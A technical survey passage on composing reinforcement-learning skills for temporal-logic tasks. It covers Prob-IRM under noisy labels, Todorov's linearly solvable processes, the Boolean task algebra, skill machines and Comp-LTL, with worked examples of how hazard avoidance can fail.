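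Prob-IRM, a method by Parać and colleagues, also learns the reward machine itself from noisy traces. In their 2024 tests in the office world, its agents often performed as well as agents with handcrafted machines, though not on the hardest task at the two highest noise levels. When all the relevant sensors were noisy, the method became unreliable if detections were correct less than about 75% of the time. They also tried accepting every detection above a fixed confidence threshold. When detections were 80% reliable, a threshold of 0.7 worked well, but at 0.9 the agents learned nothing.

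In November 2026, *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* extended the evaluation to continuous environments. Prob-IRM again performed about as well as methods with handcrafted reward machines, and it outperformed recurrent neural networks, which have to learn what information to retain.

Other recent work changes where the labels come from. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) replaces the separate labelling function with conditions on the transitions that test the environment state directly. *RM-VLM* (2026) turns a task description in ordinary language into a reward machine grounded in images. Both approaches can still misread the environment, since a condition on a position can be wrong if the position sensor is wrong, and an image model can mistake a poster for a coffee machine.

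The 2024 results for Prob-IRM also depend on the assumption that the environment always reports correctly whether an episode ended in success, failure or neither. An agent may be unsure whether it stepped on a decoration, but it is still trained on the correct outcome. A robot that had to judge its own success with the same faulty sensors could learn to break decorations it cannot see.

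## Combining value functions with "and", "or" and "not"

LPOPL and the Logical Options Framework reuse each learned skill unchanged. An agent can also combine the values of several skills into a new skill. For example, an agent that has learned to reach coffee and to reach mail might use those values to find a place with both, or one with mail but no coffee. In one class of decision process, a weighted sum of values gives an exactly optimal skill that still avoids what the original skills avoid, even when the environment is random.

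### Adding desirabilities

Todorov (2009), in *Compositionality of optimal control laws*, studied linearly solvable decision processes. Such a process has passive dynamics p(x′ | x), the probability of moving from state x to state x′ if the agent does nothing. The agent does not choose from a list of actions. It replaces p with any distribution u(x′ | x) it likes, provided that u gives no probability to moves that are impossible under p. Each step costs

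q(x) + KL(u ‖ p).

Here q(x) ≥ 0 is a running cost, and KL(u ‖ p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(u/p) under u. It grows as u departs from p. The run ends at a boundary state, where the agent incurs a final cost f(x).

Let v(x) be the lowest expected total cost from x. Todorov defines the desirability of x as z(x) = e^(−v(x)), which is 1 if no cost lies ahead and close to 0 if the cost is high. It satisfies

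z(x) = e^(−q(x)) × the sum over x′ of p(x′ | x) z(x′),

and the optimal control is

u*(x′ | x) = p(x′ | x) z(x′) / (the sum over y of p(y | x) z(y)).

This equation is linear in z, whereas the usual equation for optimal values contains a maximum over actions. Suppose z₁ and z₂ solve two tasks that share p, q and the boundary states, and differ only in their final costs. Then w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ solves any such task whose boundary desirabilities are the same weighted sum of the two tasks' boundary desirabilities. *Hierarchy through Composition with Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) uses this property to build a hierarchy of skills, and *Generalization of Safe Optimal Control Actions on Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (2021) extends it to teams of agents.

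Suppose an agent in a corridor drifts to the coffee machine with probability 0.5, to the mail room with probability 0.3 and onto a decoration with probability 0.2. All three are boundary states, and e^(−q) is 0.9. In the coffee task, the coffee machine has desirability 1 and the other two have 0, so the corridor has desirability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. In the mail task, the corridor has desirability 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The sum, 0.72, is what the equation gives for the task "coffee or mail", since 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.72. For this combined task, the optimal control goes to the coffee machine with probability 0.625, to the mail room with probability 0.375 and onto the decoration with probability 0.

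The sum therefore acts as an "or". "And" has no matching rule, because the product of two solutions of a linear equation need not be a solution.

### Why a forbidden state stays forbidden

The decoration received probability 0 because both tasks gave it an infinite final cost, and so a desirability of e^(−∞) = 0. (This is a limiting case, since Todorov's final costs are finite.) More generally, if a hazard h has zero desirability in every component task, its desirability in the sum is w₁ × 0 + w₂ × 0 = 0. The factor z(h) in the formula for u* then makes the probability of moving to h zero.

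The linear equation also gives zero desirability to dead ends, the states from which every path under the passive dynamics leads to a hazard. From a state with positive desirability, the controller moves only to other states with positive desirability, so it never reaches a hazard. If every step also has a cost of at least some fixed positive amount, a finite expected cost implies a finite expected number of steps, so the run ends at an acceptable state with probability one.

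Every part must exclude the hazard. If the agent learned the mail task without regard to decorations, the decorations have positive desirability in that part and therefore in the sum.

### Control over probabilities

This guarantee depends on the agent setting the transition probabilities directly. In the corridor, the agent removed a 20% chance of drifting onto the decoration and incurred a KL penalty of log(1/0.8) ≈ 0.22. Most robots can only choose among actions whose outcomes have fixed probabilities. If every available action has a 1% chance of ending on the decoration, no policy can reduce the risk below 1%.

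For systems with continuous motion, the restriction is that the noise and the controls must act in the same subspace (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2012, *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control*). If gusts push a robot sideways, its motors must be able to push sideways too. The motors must also be strong enough to apply the optimal control. Suppose a robot moves on a line with a hazard at one end, a goal at the other, no running cost and noise of strength σ. Its desirability is proportional to its distance from the hazard, and Todorov's formula for the optimal control then gives a push of σ² divided by that distance. This push grows without limit as the robot nears the hazard, so a motor with a maximum force cannot follow the optimal control.

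Approximation can also destroy the guarantee, because the guarantee depends on an exact zero. If the agent estimates the decoration's desirability as 0.01 in each part instead of 0, the composed controller in the corridor steps on it with probability 0.2 × 0.02 / 0.804 ≈ 0.005. The same kind of error has a much larger effect far from the goal. If the remaining cost is about 7, the correct desirabilities of the safe neighbouring states are only about 0.001. An error of 0.001 then makes the decoration look as desirable as the safe states, and the controller steps on it with probability 0.2, the same as with no control.

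An engineer who knows where the hazards are can set their desirability to zero, but the agent must still learn which other states are dead ends. Sampling has an advantage here because its estimate for a dead end is exactly zero, however few runs the agent samples. *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (2025) writes a state's desirability as an average, over runs of the passive dynamics, of a quantity that shrinks exponentially with the run's total cost, and a run that ends on a hazard contributes zero to that average. The likely mistake is to give zero to a safe state because no sampled run from it reached the goal.

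Approximation by a fixed set of functions does not guarantee that the desirability z stays positive, and the cost −log z is undefined where z is zero or negative. Todorov mixed 40 or 70 basic components to approximate the solutions for a disc-shaped region with 24,520 interior states and 4,163 boundary states. The desirabilities were accurate over most of the disc, but some fell to zero or below near the boundary, which is where the hazards would be in a safety problem.

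### The Boolean task algebra

For agents that choose among ordinary actions, Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020), in *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning*, developed rules for all three logical operators. They consider tasks that end when the agent reaches one of a set of goal states, without discounting. Their assumptions are:

- All tasks share the same states, actions and transitions.
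- Transitions are deterministic.
- The tasks' rewards differ only at the goal states.
- Each goal earns one of two rewards, a high one if the task accepts it and a low one if it does not.

The last assumption makes the tasks a true Boolean algebra, in which, for example, "A and not A" is the task that accepts nothing. The composition formulas hold without this assumption. *Composition and Zero-Shot Transfer with Lattice Structures in Reinforcement Learning*, by Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, later placed the formulas in the more general setting of lattices.

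Ordinary value functions do not contain enough information to combine skills with "and". For example, an agent might have four rooms to move between, each with a goal at its centre. One skill reaches either of the top rooms and another reaches either of the left rooms. If the agent is in the bottom-right room, the value of the "top" skill reflects the way to the top-right room, and the value of the "left" skill reflects the way to the bottom-left room. Neither value contains information about the top-left room, the only room that satisfies both skills' goals.

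Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore use a goal-oriented value function Q(s, g, a), the return from taking action a in state s and then acting optimally to end at goal g. If the agent ends at a different goal, it receives a negative reward of at most (r_min − r_max) × D, where r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest rewards and D is the number of steps between the two states that are furthest apart. With rewards from −0.1 to 2 and D = 20, this bound is −42. The penalty is large enough that ending at the wrong goal is never worthwhile, so the agent learns to reach every goal it can, including those the current task does not accept.

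The formulas for combining tasks A and B apply separately to each state, goal and action:

- A or B: max(Q_A, Q_B)
- A and B: min(Q_A, Q_B)
- not A: Q_all + Q_none − Q_A

Q_all is the value function of the task that accepts every goal, and Q_none is the value function of the task that accepts none. The formula for "not" is a reflection that swaps the higher and lower of these two values. The agent takes the action with the largest value over all goals.

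In their four-room experiments, each step earned −0.1 and an accepted goal earned 2. Suppose that a rejected goal earns −0.1, and that the agent is in the bottom-right room, 2 steps from that room's goal, 7 from the bottom-left one, 8 from the top-right one and 15 from the top-left one. The values of the best first action towards each goal are then:

| Goal | Top | Left | Top and left | Top or left | Not top |
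|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-left | 0.5 | 0.5 | **0.5** | 0.5 | −1.6 |
| Top-right | **1.2** | −0.9 | −0.9 | 1.2 | −0.9 |
| Bottom-left | −0.8 | **1.3** | −0.8 | **1.3** | 1.3 |
| Bottom-right | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | **1.8** |

The largest value in each column, in bold, marks the goal the agent heads for. In every case, that goal is the nearest one that satisfies the expression.

The formulas are exact because the route to a goal does not depend on the task. Each value is the reward R collected on the way to g, which is the same for every task, plus the reward at g. If tasks A and B give rewards r_A and r_B at g, then max(R + r_A, R + r_B) = R + max(r_A, r_B), so combining the values is the same as combining the rewards. The same reasoning works for min and for the reflection.

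An optimal policy does not always complete the task. If the top-left goal were 24 steps away, going there would have a value of −0.4 for "top and left", and the agent would do better by stopping in the bottom-right room for −0.3. The two goal rewards differ by 2.1 and each step subtracts 0.1, so the agent stops at a wrong goal if the correct one is more than 21 steps further away. An engineer who wants the agent to always complete the task must make the difference in rewards larger than the total penalty for any possible detour.

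With two base skills, the agent can solve 16 tasks, one for each subset of the four rooms. In 2020, Nangue Tasse and colleagues also trained a neural network to collect blue objects and to collect squares in a video game. Without further training, the agent then collected blue squares, and objects that were blue or square but not both.

### Recording what happened on the way

In this algebra, "not blue" means "end at a goal that is not blue". Unlike an avoidance clause, it does not require the agent to stay out of blue regions on the way. The value function for a goal depends on where the agent finishes and how long it takes, so two equally long routes to the same button have the same value even if one crosses a blue region.

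In *Skill Machines*, Nangue Tasse and colleagues solve this by making the route part of the goal. Their skill primitives are goal-oriented value functions, one for each proposition or constraint, with two additions to the environment. The state includes a record k of the constraints violated so far, and a terminate action lets the agent decide when to stop. If C is the set of propositions that the agent monitors as constraints, a move from s to s′ updates the record to

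k′ = k ∪ ((L(s) ⊕ L(s′)) ∩ C),

where ⊕ gives the propositions that are true in one of the two states but not in the other. When the agent terminates, the goal it has achieved consists of the propositions true at that point together with the record.

If d is a monitored proposition, let d̂ stand for its entry in the record. An agent that walks to the coffee machine and stops there achieves {c}, but if it crossed a decoration on the way, it achieves {c, d̂}. These are different goals with different values. The coffee stage of the running example becomes

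c ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬d̂,

which accepts {c} and rejects {c, d̂}. In the robot example from *Skill Machines*, reaching the button cleanly and reaching it after crossing a blue region are different goals for the same reason.

The record contains changes rather than visits. If the agent starts outside every blue region, an entry for blue means it has gone into one. If it starts inside one, the entry means it has left. A single record can therefore represent both "always stay out" and "always stay in".

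The terminate action lets the agent pass through a goal without ending the task. It also gives every primitive the same states and transitions, as the algebra requires. The drawback is that each monitored proposition can double the number of states. The office experiments in *Skill Machines* used ten propositions but monitored only decorations. Experiments in a video game monitored all five propositions, which multiplies the number of states by up to 32.

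If the only route to the coffee machine crosses a decoration, the agent cannot reach any acceptable goal. The composed values then give it no reason to avoid the decorations, so the proof for skill machines assumes that the agent can always achieve what the task requires.

### How errors pass through the operators

Learned values are rarely exact, but if each is within e of its true value, the maximum of two learned values is also within e of the true maximum. It is at most e too high because neither input is more than e too high, and at most e too low because the input with the larger true value is at most e too low. The same argument applies to the minimum and to the final maximum over goals.

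Negation can triple the error because the reflection computes "not A" as Q_all + Q_none − Q_A, and the errors in these three learned values can add up. Suppose the correct values are Q_all = 1.2, Q_none = −0.9 and Q_A = −0.9, so that "not A" is worth 1.2 − 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.2. If the learned values are 1.4, −0.7 and −1.1, each has an error of 0.2, but the reflection gives 1.4 − 0.7 + 1.1 = 1.8, an error of 0.6. *Towards Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Through Temporal Logics and Zero-Shot Composition* (Nangue Tasse, 2024) proves that if each learned value has an error of at most e, the result has an error of at most e for "or" and "and" and at most 3e for "not".

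The worst-case error does not grow with the length of the expression. Two reflections with the same learned Q_all and Q_none cancel exactly, and reflecting a maximum gives the minimum of the reflections. Any expression therefore has the same learned values as one in which "not" applies only to individual base tasks. Each base task, negated or not, has an error of at most 3e, and taking maxima and minima does not increase this bound.

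Nangue Tasse also proposes a different rule for "not". Since each goal is either accepted or rejected, a correct value always equals Q_all or Q_none. The rule checks which of the two learned values is closer to Q_A and returns the other. The thesis gives a bound of e for this rule, but the bound holds only if the check picks the right one, which is certain only if the true Q_all and Q_none differ by more than 4e. Suppose the true values are 0.5 and 0, and the learned values are 0.3 and −0.2. If a rejected goal has a correct value of 0 but a learned value of 0.2, the learned value is closer to 0.3, so the rule returns −0.2 instead of 0.5. The error is 0.7, although each learned value was off by only 0.2.

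Errors in the composed values affect behaviour only if they change which action is chosen. If each value can be off by up to E, the best action may look E worse than it is and another action E better, so the best action is certain to be chosen only if its true value exceeds every other action's by more than 2E. If the expression contains a "not", E can be 3e, so this margin must exceed 6e.

With discounting, this condition is hard to meet far from the goal. Suppose the agent stands next to a decoration, and a clean route to the coffee machine takes 40 moves. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1, the first step of that route is worth 0.9³⁹ ≈ 0.016, while stepping on the decoration is worth 0. The composed values must be accurate to within 0.008 to rule out the wrong step. Because the coffee stage contains negations, the learned values may have to be accurate to within 0.0027. The wrong step lowers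 the return by only 0.016, so a small average loss in return does not imply that the agent avoids decorations.

### Adding values for "and"

Safe-Comp, the method of Chen and colleagues, also uses goal-oriented values, but its goals are labelled regions rather than final states or sets of labels. It takes the maximum of the regions' values for "or", as in the Boolean task algebra, and their sum for "and". For "not g", it takes the largest value among all regions other than g, so the agent heads for one of those.

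The sum can choose the wrong place. Suppose the coffee machine is one step to the east and a kitchen that has both coffee and mail is five steps to the west. The task is to be somewhere with both, and γ is 0.9:

| First step | Value for coffee | Value for mail | Sum | Value for the goal {coffee, mail} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 1.00 | 0.53 | **1.53** | 0.53 |
| West | 0.81 | 0.66 | 1.47 | **0.66** |

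The sum favours the coffee machine because it is so close, even though it has no mail. A goal-oriented value function with a separate entry for {coffee, mail} favours the kitchen.

Chen and colleagues warn that averaging values for "and" may be suboptimal if the two objectives overlap little. Summing the values instead would rank the actions in the same order, because the sum of n values is n times their average. Errors also add up in a sum, so if each value is within e of its true value, the sum of n values is only guaranteed to be within ne of the true sum.

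In a linearly solvable process, adding desirabilities gives "or" because they are exponentials of negative costs. Adding ordinary values corresponds to multiplying such exponentials, which favours actions that do reasonably well on every part of the task. This resembles "and" but does not identify the states where all the conditions hold at once.

### Random transitions

The Boolean task algebra can fail when transitions are random, even if every learned value is exact. Suppose the task is to reach coffee or mail without stepping on a decoration, and the agent has two possible actions:

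| Action | Ends at coffee | Ends at mail | Ends on a decoration | Best value for one goal | Satisfaction probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | **1.0** |
| Right | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | **0.7** | 0.7 |

The single-goal values are 0.5 and 0.5 for the left action, and 0.7 and 0 for the right one. The composed policy takes the maximum and goes right, so it breaks a decoration in three runs out of ten, even though the left action never does. The penalty for ending at the wrong goal makes this worse, because mail counts as a wrong goal while the agent is aiming for coffee. With a penalty of M, the left action is worth 0.5 − 0.5M and the right one 0.7 − 0.3M, so the right action's advantage grows with M. Nangue Tasse gives a similar example with three goals in his thesis.

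With deterministic transitions, an action followed by a fixed policy ends at one particular goal, so the best single goal determines the value of a set of acceptable goals. With random transitions, the satisfaction probability is the sum of the probabilities of ending at each goal in the set.

Adding the goal values does not solve the problem, because each is calculated for an agent that spends the rest of the run pursuing that goal. Suppose a third action leads to a junction from which the agent can try for coffee or for mail, with a 0.6 chance of success either way. The values sum to 1.2, more than the left action's 1.0, but the agent can try for only one, so it succeeds with probability 0.6.

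Skill primitives avoid the problem when the outcomes have the same labels. If the left action led to one of two coffee machines, both outcomes would count as the goal {c}, and the action's value would be 1. But the record of violated constraints can split a goal again. If the agent also monitors the mail room, then reaching coffee after passing through it is a different goal from reaching coffee directly. An action that always reaches coffee but passes through the mail room half the time then has a value of only 0.5 for each goal, even if the task allows both. The more propositions the agent monitors, the more often its goals split.

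The loss is bounded, at least without the wrong-goal penalty. If the task accepts k goals, at least one of them accounts for at least 1/k of the best policy's probability of success. The value for reaching that goal alone is at least as high as this share. An agent that follows the largest single-goal value at each step does at least as well as that value, provided that its runs always end. Its probability of satisfying the task is therefore at least 1/k of the best possible, which is a weak guarantee when k is large.

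Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026), in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, show how far the problem extends with an example that has n goals and one action for every non-empty set of goals. An action for a set of m goals has a penalty of 0.5/m² and leads to each of them with probability 1/m. If the agent wants goals 1 and 2, the action for exactly those two is worth 1 − 0.125 = 0.875, while the action for goal 1 alone is worth 0.5 and the action for goals 1, 2 and 3 is worth about 0.61. The best action for any set of wanted goals is the one for exactly that set. With 16 goals there are 65,535 sets, each with a different best action, so an agent cannot get all of them right by taking maxima or weighted averages over a small collection of value functions. They note that the result does not hold in some special cases, and cite work on linearly solvable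 processes as an example.

### Two value functions are enough

The main result of Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof simplifies the algebra for deterministic environments. A task's goal-oriented values are the same as in Q_all for goals the task accepts and the same as in Q_none for goals it rejects. In the four-room table, the entries for the top-left room are 0.5 in every column that accepts it and −1.6 in the one that does not. An agent therefore needs to learn only Q_all and Q_none. Nangue Tasse's thesis contains the same observation, and *Skill Machines* already trains just two value functions. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof use the observation to change how the agent combines skills. They use ordinary set operations to find which goals satisfy the expression, then copy the values for each goal from Q_all or Q_none.

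This method needs no arithmetic on learned values, so its error is at most e for any expression, including those with "not". In experiments in buildings with 4, 8 and 16 goals, it reached the optimal policy with less training than the original method, which combines several base tasks. In the office gridworld, both methods ended with almost the same success rates on four temporal-logic tasks, including the running example.

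They also tested random transitions, in which a move went in one of the three other directions with probability p, for values of p from 0 to 0.5. They retrained the value functions for each p and, with 16 goals, evaluated 682 tasks. When p was low, both methods stayed close to the optimal return. As p rose, both fell below it, and the original method fell further. In 2020, Nangue Tasse and colleagues had run similar tests in a four-room building and found policies that were identical to the optimal ones or very close to them.

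Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof suggest that learning errors cause the difference between the methods, and they call negation "particularly problematic" because it combines three approximate values. Learning errors are probably responsible, because for a single goal, the agent faces the same decision process in every task that accepts it, even with random transitions. With exact values, the two methods would therefore produce identical policies at every p, and the counterexamples above would affect both equally. The original method's worst-case error is 3e for expressions of any length, but each maximum tends to select a value that is too high, so longer expressions may come closer to that worst case. The advantage disappeared in a video game where neural networks learned the values, and the researchers attribute this to the game's simpler tasks.

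These experiments are a mild test of avoidance. A room's goal ends the run only if the agent chooses to stay there, and the stay action never fails. So a slip can delay the agent but, unlike the right-hand action in the coffee-and-mail example, cannot end the run at the wrong goal. The researchers also measured returns in the rooms, which contained no hazards, so the results do not show how often a composed policy would slip onto a decoration.

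## How skill machines choose a combined skill for each stage of a task

The Boolean operators give an agent a skill for any condition it might have to bring about, but they do not determine which condition it should pursue at each stage of a task. Skill machines add this decision. A skill machine has the same states and transitions as the task's reward machine, but each state supplies a skill instead of a reward. Nangue Tasse and colleagues define the skill for machine state u by

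δ_Q(u)(s, k, a) = the maximum over goals g of Q_σ(s, k, g, a),

where s is the environment state, k is the record of violated constraints, and σ is a Boolean expression chosen for u. Q_σ is the combination of skill primitives for that expression. The agent takes the action with the largest value. The label of the state it lands in then determines the next machine state, and so the next skill.

### From reward machine to skills

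Nangue Tasse and colleagues choose each expression by value iteration over the reward machine alone, as in reward shaping. The value of a transition is its reward plus γ times the value of the machine state it leads to. With γ = 0.9, the running example gives:

| Machine state | Label | Leads to | Value | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee needed | c ∧ ¬d | office needed | 0.9 | reach |
| Coffee needed | ¬c ∧ ¬d | coffee needed | 0.81 | none |
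| Coffee needed | d | failed | 0 | avoid |
| Office needed | o ∧ ¬d | accepted | 1 | reach |
| Office needed | ¬o ∧ ¬d | office needed | 0.9 | none |
| Office needed | d | failed | 0 | avoid |

In each machine state, the agent tries to cause the most valuable transition and treats every transition of value zero as a constraint. The expression for "coffee needed" is therefore c ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬d̂, where d̂ is the record's entry for decorations, and the expression for "office needed" is o ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬d̂. The agent combines its primitives for c, o, d and d̂ according to these expressions, without further training.

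The only reward is 1 for acceptance, so a transition has value zero exactly when it is fatal, meaning that no later sequence of labels leads to acceptance. Discounting makes the chosen transition lead towards acceptance, since the next machine state is worth 1/γ times as much as the current one. Without discounting, staying in "coffee needed" would be worth as much as fetching the coffee.

This plan ignores distances in the environment. For example, a task might accept either a parcel, or coffee followed by mail. Fetching the parcel takes one transition and is worth 1, while fetching the coffee is worth 0.9. The agent goes for the parcel even if the parcel is 50 moves away and both the coffee and the mail are within 6. The policy may be slow, but it still completes the task.

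### Two theorems

*Skill Machines* proves in Theorem 3.3 that, for any optimal policy of a reward-machine task, there exists a skill machine for which the optimal action is always among those with the largest value.

The theorem is weak because it holds even when the optimal action only ties for the largest value. If an expression accepts no goal, every action that does not end the skill has value zero, so all of these actions tie and a machine made of such useless skills satisfies the theorem. Even a useful expression may be unable to single out the optimal action. For example, if two coffee machines both produce the label {c}, the skill for c goes to the nearer one, even if the other gives a shorter route to the office.

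Theorem 3.4 guarantees that the machine the algorithm builds yields a satisficing composed policy if the task can be satisfied and the agent can achieve, from any environment state, every expression on the reward machine's transitions. Nangue Tasse and colleagues' very short proof relies on this reachability assumption and on the optimality of the composed skills and of value iteration.

### What "achievable from any state" has to mean

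The assumption is too weak if it applies to each expression separately. Suppose the only corridor to an office's coffee machine has a decoration across its whole width. The agent can start anywhere and reach a cell that satisfies any one of c ∧ ¬d, o ∧ ¬d and d. Yet if it starts on the other side of the decoration from the coffee machine, no run satisfies the task. For the avoidance half of the theorem, the agent must be able to achieve the combined expression c ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬d̂, which requires a route to the coffee machine that keeps the record d̂ false.

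The assumption is too strong in another respect. The record contains changes in either direction, so an agent that starts on a decoration adds d̂ to its record when it steps off. It cannot achieve c ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬d̂ from that start, so the assumption is false in any office with a decoration. The proof requires clean routes only from the states where a stage can begin, which are the task's start states and the states where earlier stages can end.

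With this reading, the avoidance argument works for deterministic transitions and exact skills. The value of an action decreases with the length of the shortest clean route that begins with it, and is zero if no such route exists. Stepping onto a decoration has value zero because no later move removes d̂ from the record. A clean route exists, so some other action has a positive value, and the agent takes that one. Each move brings the agent one step closer to the coffee machine until it arrives.

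The completion half has a further gap. Consider the formula

F(c ∧ X(¬m U o)),

which requires the agent to fetch coffee and then reach the office without entering the mail room (m) in between. If it enters the mail room, it must fetch coffee again. From "office needed", the label m leads back to "coffee needed" and is worth 0.81. Since this is not zero, the algorithm does not treat the mail room as something to avoid.

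If the shortest route from the only coffee machine to the office goes through the mail room, the agent alternates forever between entering the mail room and going back for coffee, although a longer route would complete the task. Transitions are deterministic, the skills are optimal and the agent can reach every room from every other, so the theorem's conclusion can fail even though its assumptions hold. The theorem needs an extra condition, for example that the agent's route causes no transition to a less valuable machine state. Alternatively, the algorithm could avoid such transitions, as the reach-avoid pairs of Jackermeier and colleagues already do. The running example is unaffected because its automaton never moves backwards.

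### A room that locks on entry

A single room can violate the reachability assumptions that Nangue Tasse and colleagues call "mild" on their project page. Suppose one coffee machine is in a kitchen 6 moves away, and another is in a storeroom 3 moves away whose door locks behind anyone who enters.

Both coffee machines satisfy c ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬d̂. At γ = 0.9, the first step towards the storeroom has a value of 0.9² = 0.81, and the first step towards the kitchen has a value of 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. The agent therefore goes to the storeroom, where it gets coffee that it can never deliver. It avoids the decorations but has zero probability of completing the task, although the kitchen route would succeed with certainty.

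Training the primitives further would not help because they are already optimal. Value iteration assigns a value of 1 to "office needed" wherever the agent is standing, so the plan cannot account for the locked door. An engineer could add a proposition for the storeroom and forbid it in the formula, but only after someone had found the dead end.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested a similar case in the office gridworld by making a coffee cell absorbing, so that the agent could not leave it. Their theorem's assumptions exclude such a cell, because the agent cannot achieve o ∧ ¬d from it.

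### A slippery floor beside a decoration

One way random transitions affect the theorem is by making "achievable" ambiguous. If every route to the coffee machine crosses a wet patch where the agent has a 1% chance of sliding onto a decoration, a run that avoids decorations is possible from any starting point, but no policy succeeds with probability above 0.99.

A stricter version of the assumption would require that, from every state where a stage can begin, some policy reaches the coffee cleanly with probability one. But even with an exactly optimal skill, the agent may not follow that policy, because discounting can give a short, slippery route a higher value than a longer, dry one. If the agent's route in each of the two stages has a 10% chance of a slide onto a decoration, its satisfaction probability is 0.9² = 0.81 instead of 1.

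Setting γ close to 1 for the skills would remove this error but not the others. Taking the maximum over goals can still lead the agent to choose the wrong action when an action may lead to several acceptable goals. The plan over the reward machine also treats every transition as certain, so if a task allows either coffee or tea, both transitions have the same value even if the agent succeeds 99% of the time with one and 10% with the other.

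### Experiments with skill machines

In experiments published in 2024, Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained 11 skill primitives in the office gridworld for 100,000 steps and reused them for four tasks. The tasks were the running example, patrolling four rooms, delivering both coffee and mail, and completing a long sequence of mail deliveries, coffee deliveries and a patrol. In every task, the agent had to avoid breaking decorations.

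Over 60 runs, the composed policies were close to optimal without further training and outperformed the reward-machine methods. The reason is visible in the long task, where a learner that starts from scratch almost never finishes by chance and so rarely receives a reward, whereas the primitives need only the reward for reaching a single goal.

Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof repeated the office experiments in 2026, and the success rate converged to 1 on all four tasks. They trained three sets of value functions and tested each on 50 episodes per task. In individual runs, the returns on the patrol and the long task sometimes fell suddenly during training. At 95% confidence, 50 successes out of 50 are consistent with a failure rate of about 6%. The office also satisfies the most important assumptions, since its transitions are deterministic and its rooms do not lock.

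Results were less reliable when neural networks learned the primitives from images. In a 2024 experiment by Nangue Tasse and colleagues, an agent collected coloured shapes in a video game. Its composed policies were close to optimal on average, but the approximate skills sometimes failed on the harder tasks. Small errors matter more when a task has many stages. If each stage independently succeeds 97% of the time, a 20-stage task succeeds only 54% of the time.

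The third set of experiments used Safety Gym, a simulator in which a robot steers by choosing a direction and a force. The robot senses cylinders, buttons and blue regions, and its tasks include reaching a button and then a cylinder without entering a blue region. The 2024 results were qualitative, showing example trajectories for several tasks. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof later measured success on six tasks, with 500 test episodes per task for each of two training runs. Success rates rose with longer training of the primitives, up to 2 million steps.

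Momentum makes the reachability assumption hard to satisfy here. A robot that reaches the button at full speed may be unable to stop before a blue region just behind the button. It then cannot complete the next stage from the state in which it touches the button, even though the same position at low speed would be safe.

### Improving the composed policy with Q-learning

When a composed policy is too slow or the assumptions fail, Nangue Tasse and colleagues recommend few-shot learning, a short period of further training on the new task. The agent runs Q-learning, or another method that can learn from actions chosen by a different policy, and uses the skill machine to guide its choices. In the office tasks, this training made the composed policies optimal.

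The agent can break decorations during this training because it sometimes acts at random. If it acts randomly on 10% of steps and chooses evenly among four directions, it has a 2.5% chance of breaking a decoration on each step it takes beside one. The satisficing theorem does not cover these random actions.

The agent's deliberate choices can remain safe in a deterministic environment. Suppose it starts with a table of zeros and picks the action with the largest value under either the new estimates or the composed skill. Stepping onto a decoration earns nothing and ends the episode, so Q-learning keeps its value at zero, and the exact composed skill also gives it zero. If a clean route exists, some other action has a positive value, so the agent prefers it. A neural network removes this protection because it may give a positive value to a fatal step that resembles a safe one.

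With enough exploration, tabular Q-learning eventually finds an optimal policy for the whole task. In a deterministic environment, that policy satisfies the specification whenever possible, because successful runs have a positive return and all others have a return of zero. The agent therefore goes to the kitchen instead of the locking storeroom and takes the longer route around the mail room. If transitions are random, the policy can still take the agent across the slippery floor, because Q-learning maximises the discounted reward.

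### Comp-LTL

A planner that knows where the regions are can avoid some of these mistakes. *Comp-LTL* (Bergeron, Serlin and Leahy, 2024) builds a graph of the environment in which each region is a node and adjacent regions are connected. It labels each connection with the skills that would take the agent across it, then combines the graph with an automaton for the formula and searches for a sequence of skills that leads to acceptance.

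The skills come from *Run-Time Task Composition with Safety Semantics* (Leahy, Mann and Serlin, 2024). In the Boolean task algebra, "not" restricts only where the agent ends up, so Leahy and colleagues train minimum-violation skills, which reach the goal while passing through as few other labelled regions as possible.

They do this with a hierarchy of penalties. The agent receives a small negative reward for an ordinary step, a penalty η times as large for a step through an unwanted region, and one at least η² times as large as the ordinary step penalty for ending in the wrong place. The multiplier η must be at least as large as the longest detour the agent might need. For example, with a step reward of −0.1 and η = 30, the penalty is 3 for a step through an unwanted region and at least 90 for a wrong ending.

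A minimum-violation skill treats all unwanted labels alike. If one route to the coffee machine crosses a decoration and the other goes through the mail room and a meeting room, the skill takes the first because it enters only one unwanted region. Leahy and colleagues also define prioritised safety, which avoids a chosen label even if that means passing through more of the others. But combining skills with prioritised safety requires extra assumptions, according to *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an earlier version of their paper.

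Comp-LTL uses minimum-violation skills and corrects their choices with the graph. In the graph, the coffee skill leads from the corridor to the decoration, so the planner rejects it there. It can instead use the mail skill, then the meeting-room skill, then the coffee skill. The same search would handle the locking storeroom if the graph showed no connection out of it.

Bergeron and colleagues remove connections when they cannot predict what a skill will do. If an agent stands between several equally distant regions labelled "a", they delete the skill for "a" from all the connections out of its current region. The remaining graph is deterministic, and they prove that any plan found in it is sound, meaning that carrying it out satisfies the formula. The planner may miss a solution, though, because an agent next to four acceptable regions might have no permitted way to go to any of them.

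The soundness theorem assumes that the learned skills behave exactly as the graph predicts. Leahy and colleagues assume deterministic transitions, and their penalties do not prevent a skill from taking risks when the floor is slippery. With the numbers above, a 10% chance of one step on a decoration carries an expected extra penalty of about 0.29, so the skill will take this risk to avoid three extra steps. It will take a 1% risk to save a single step.

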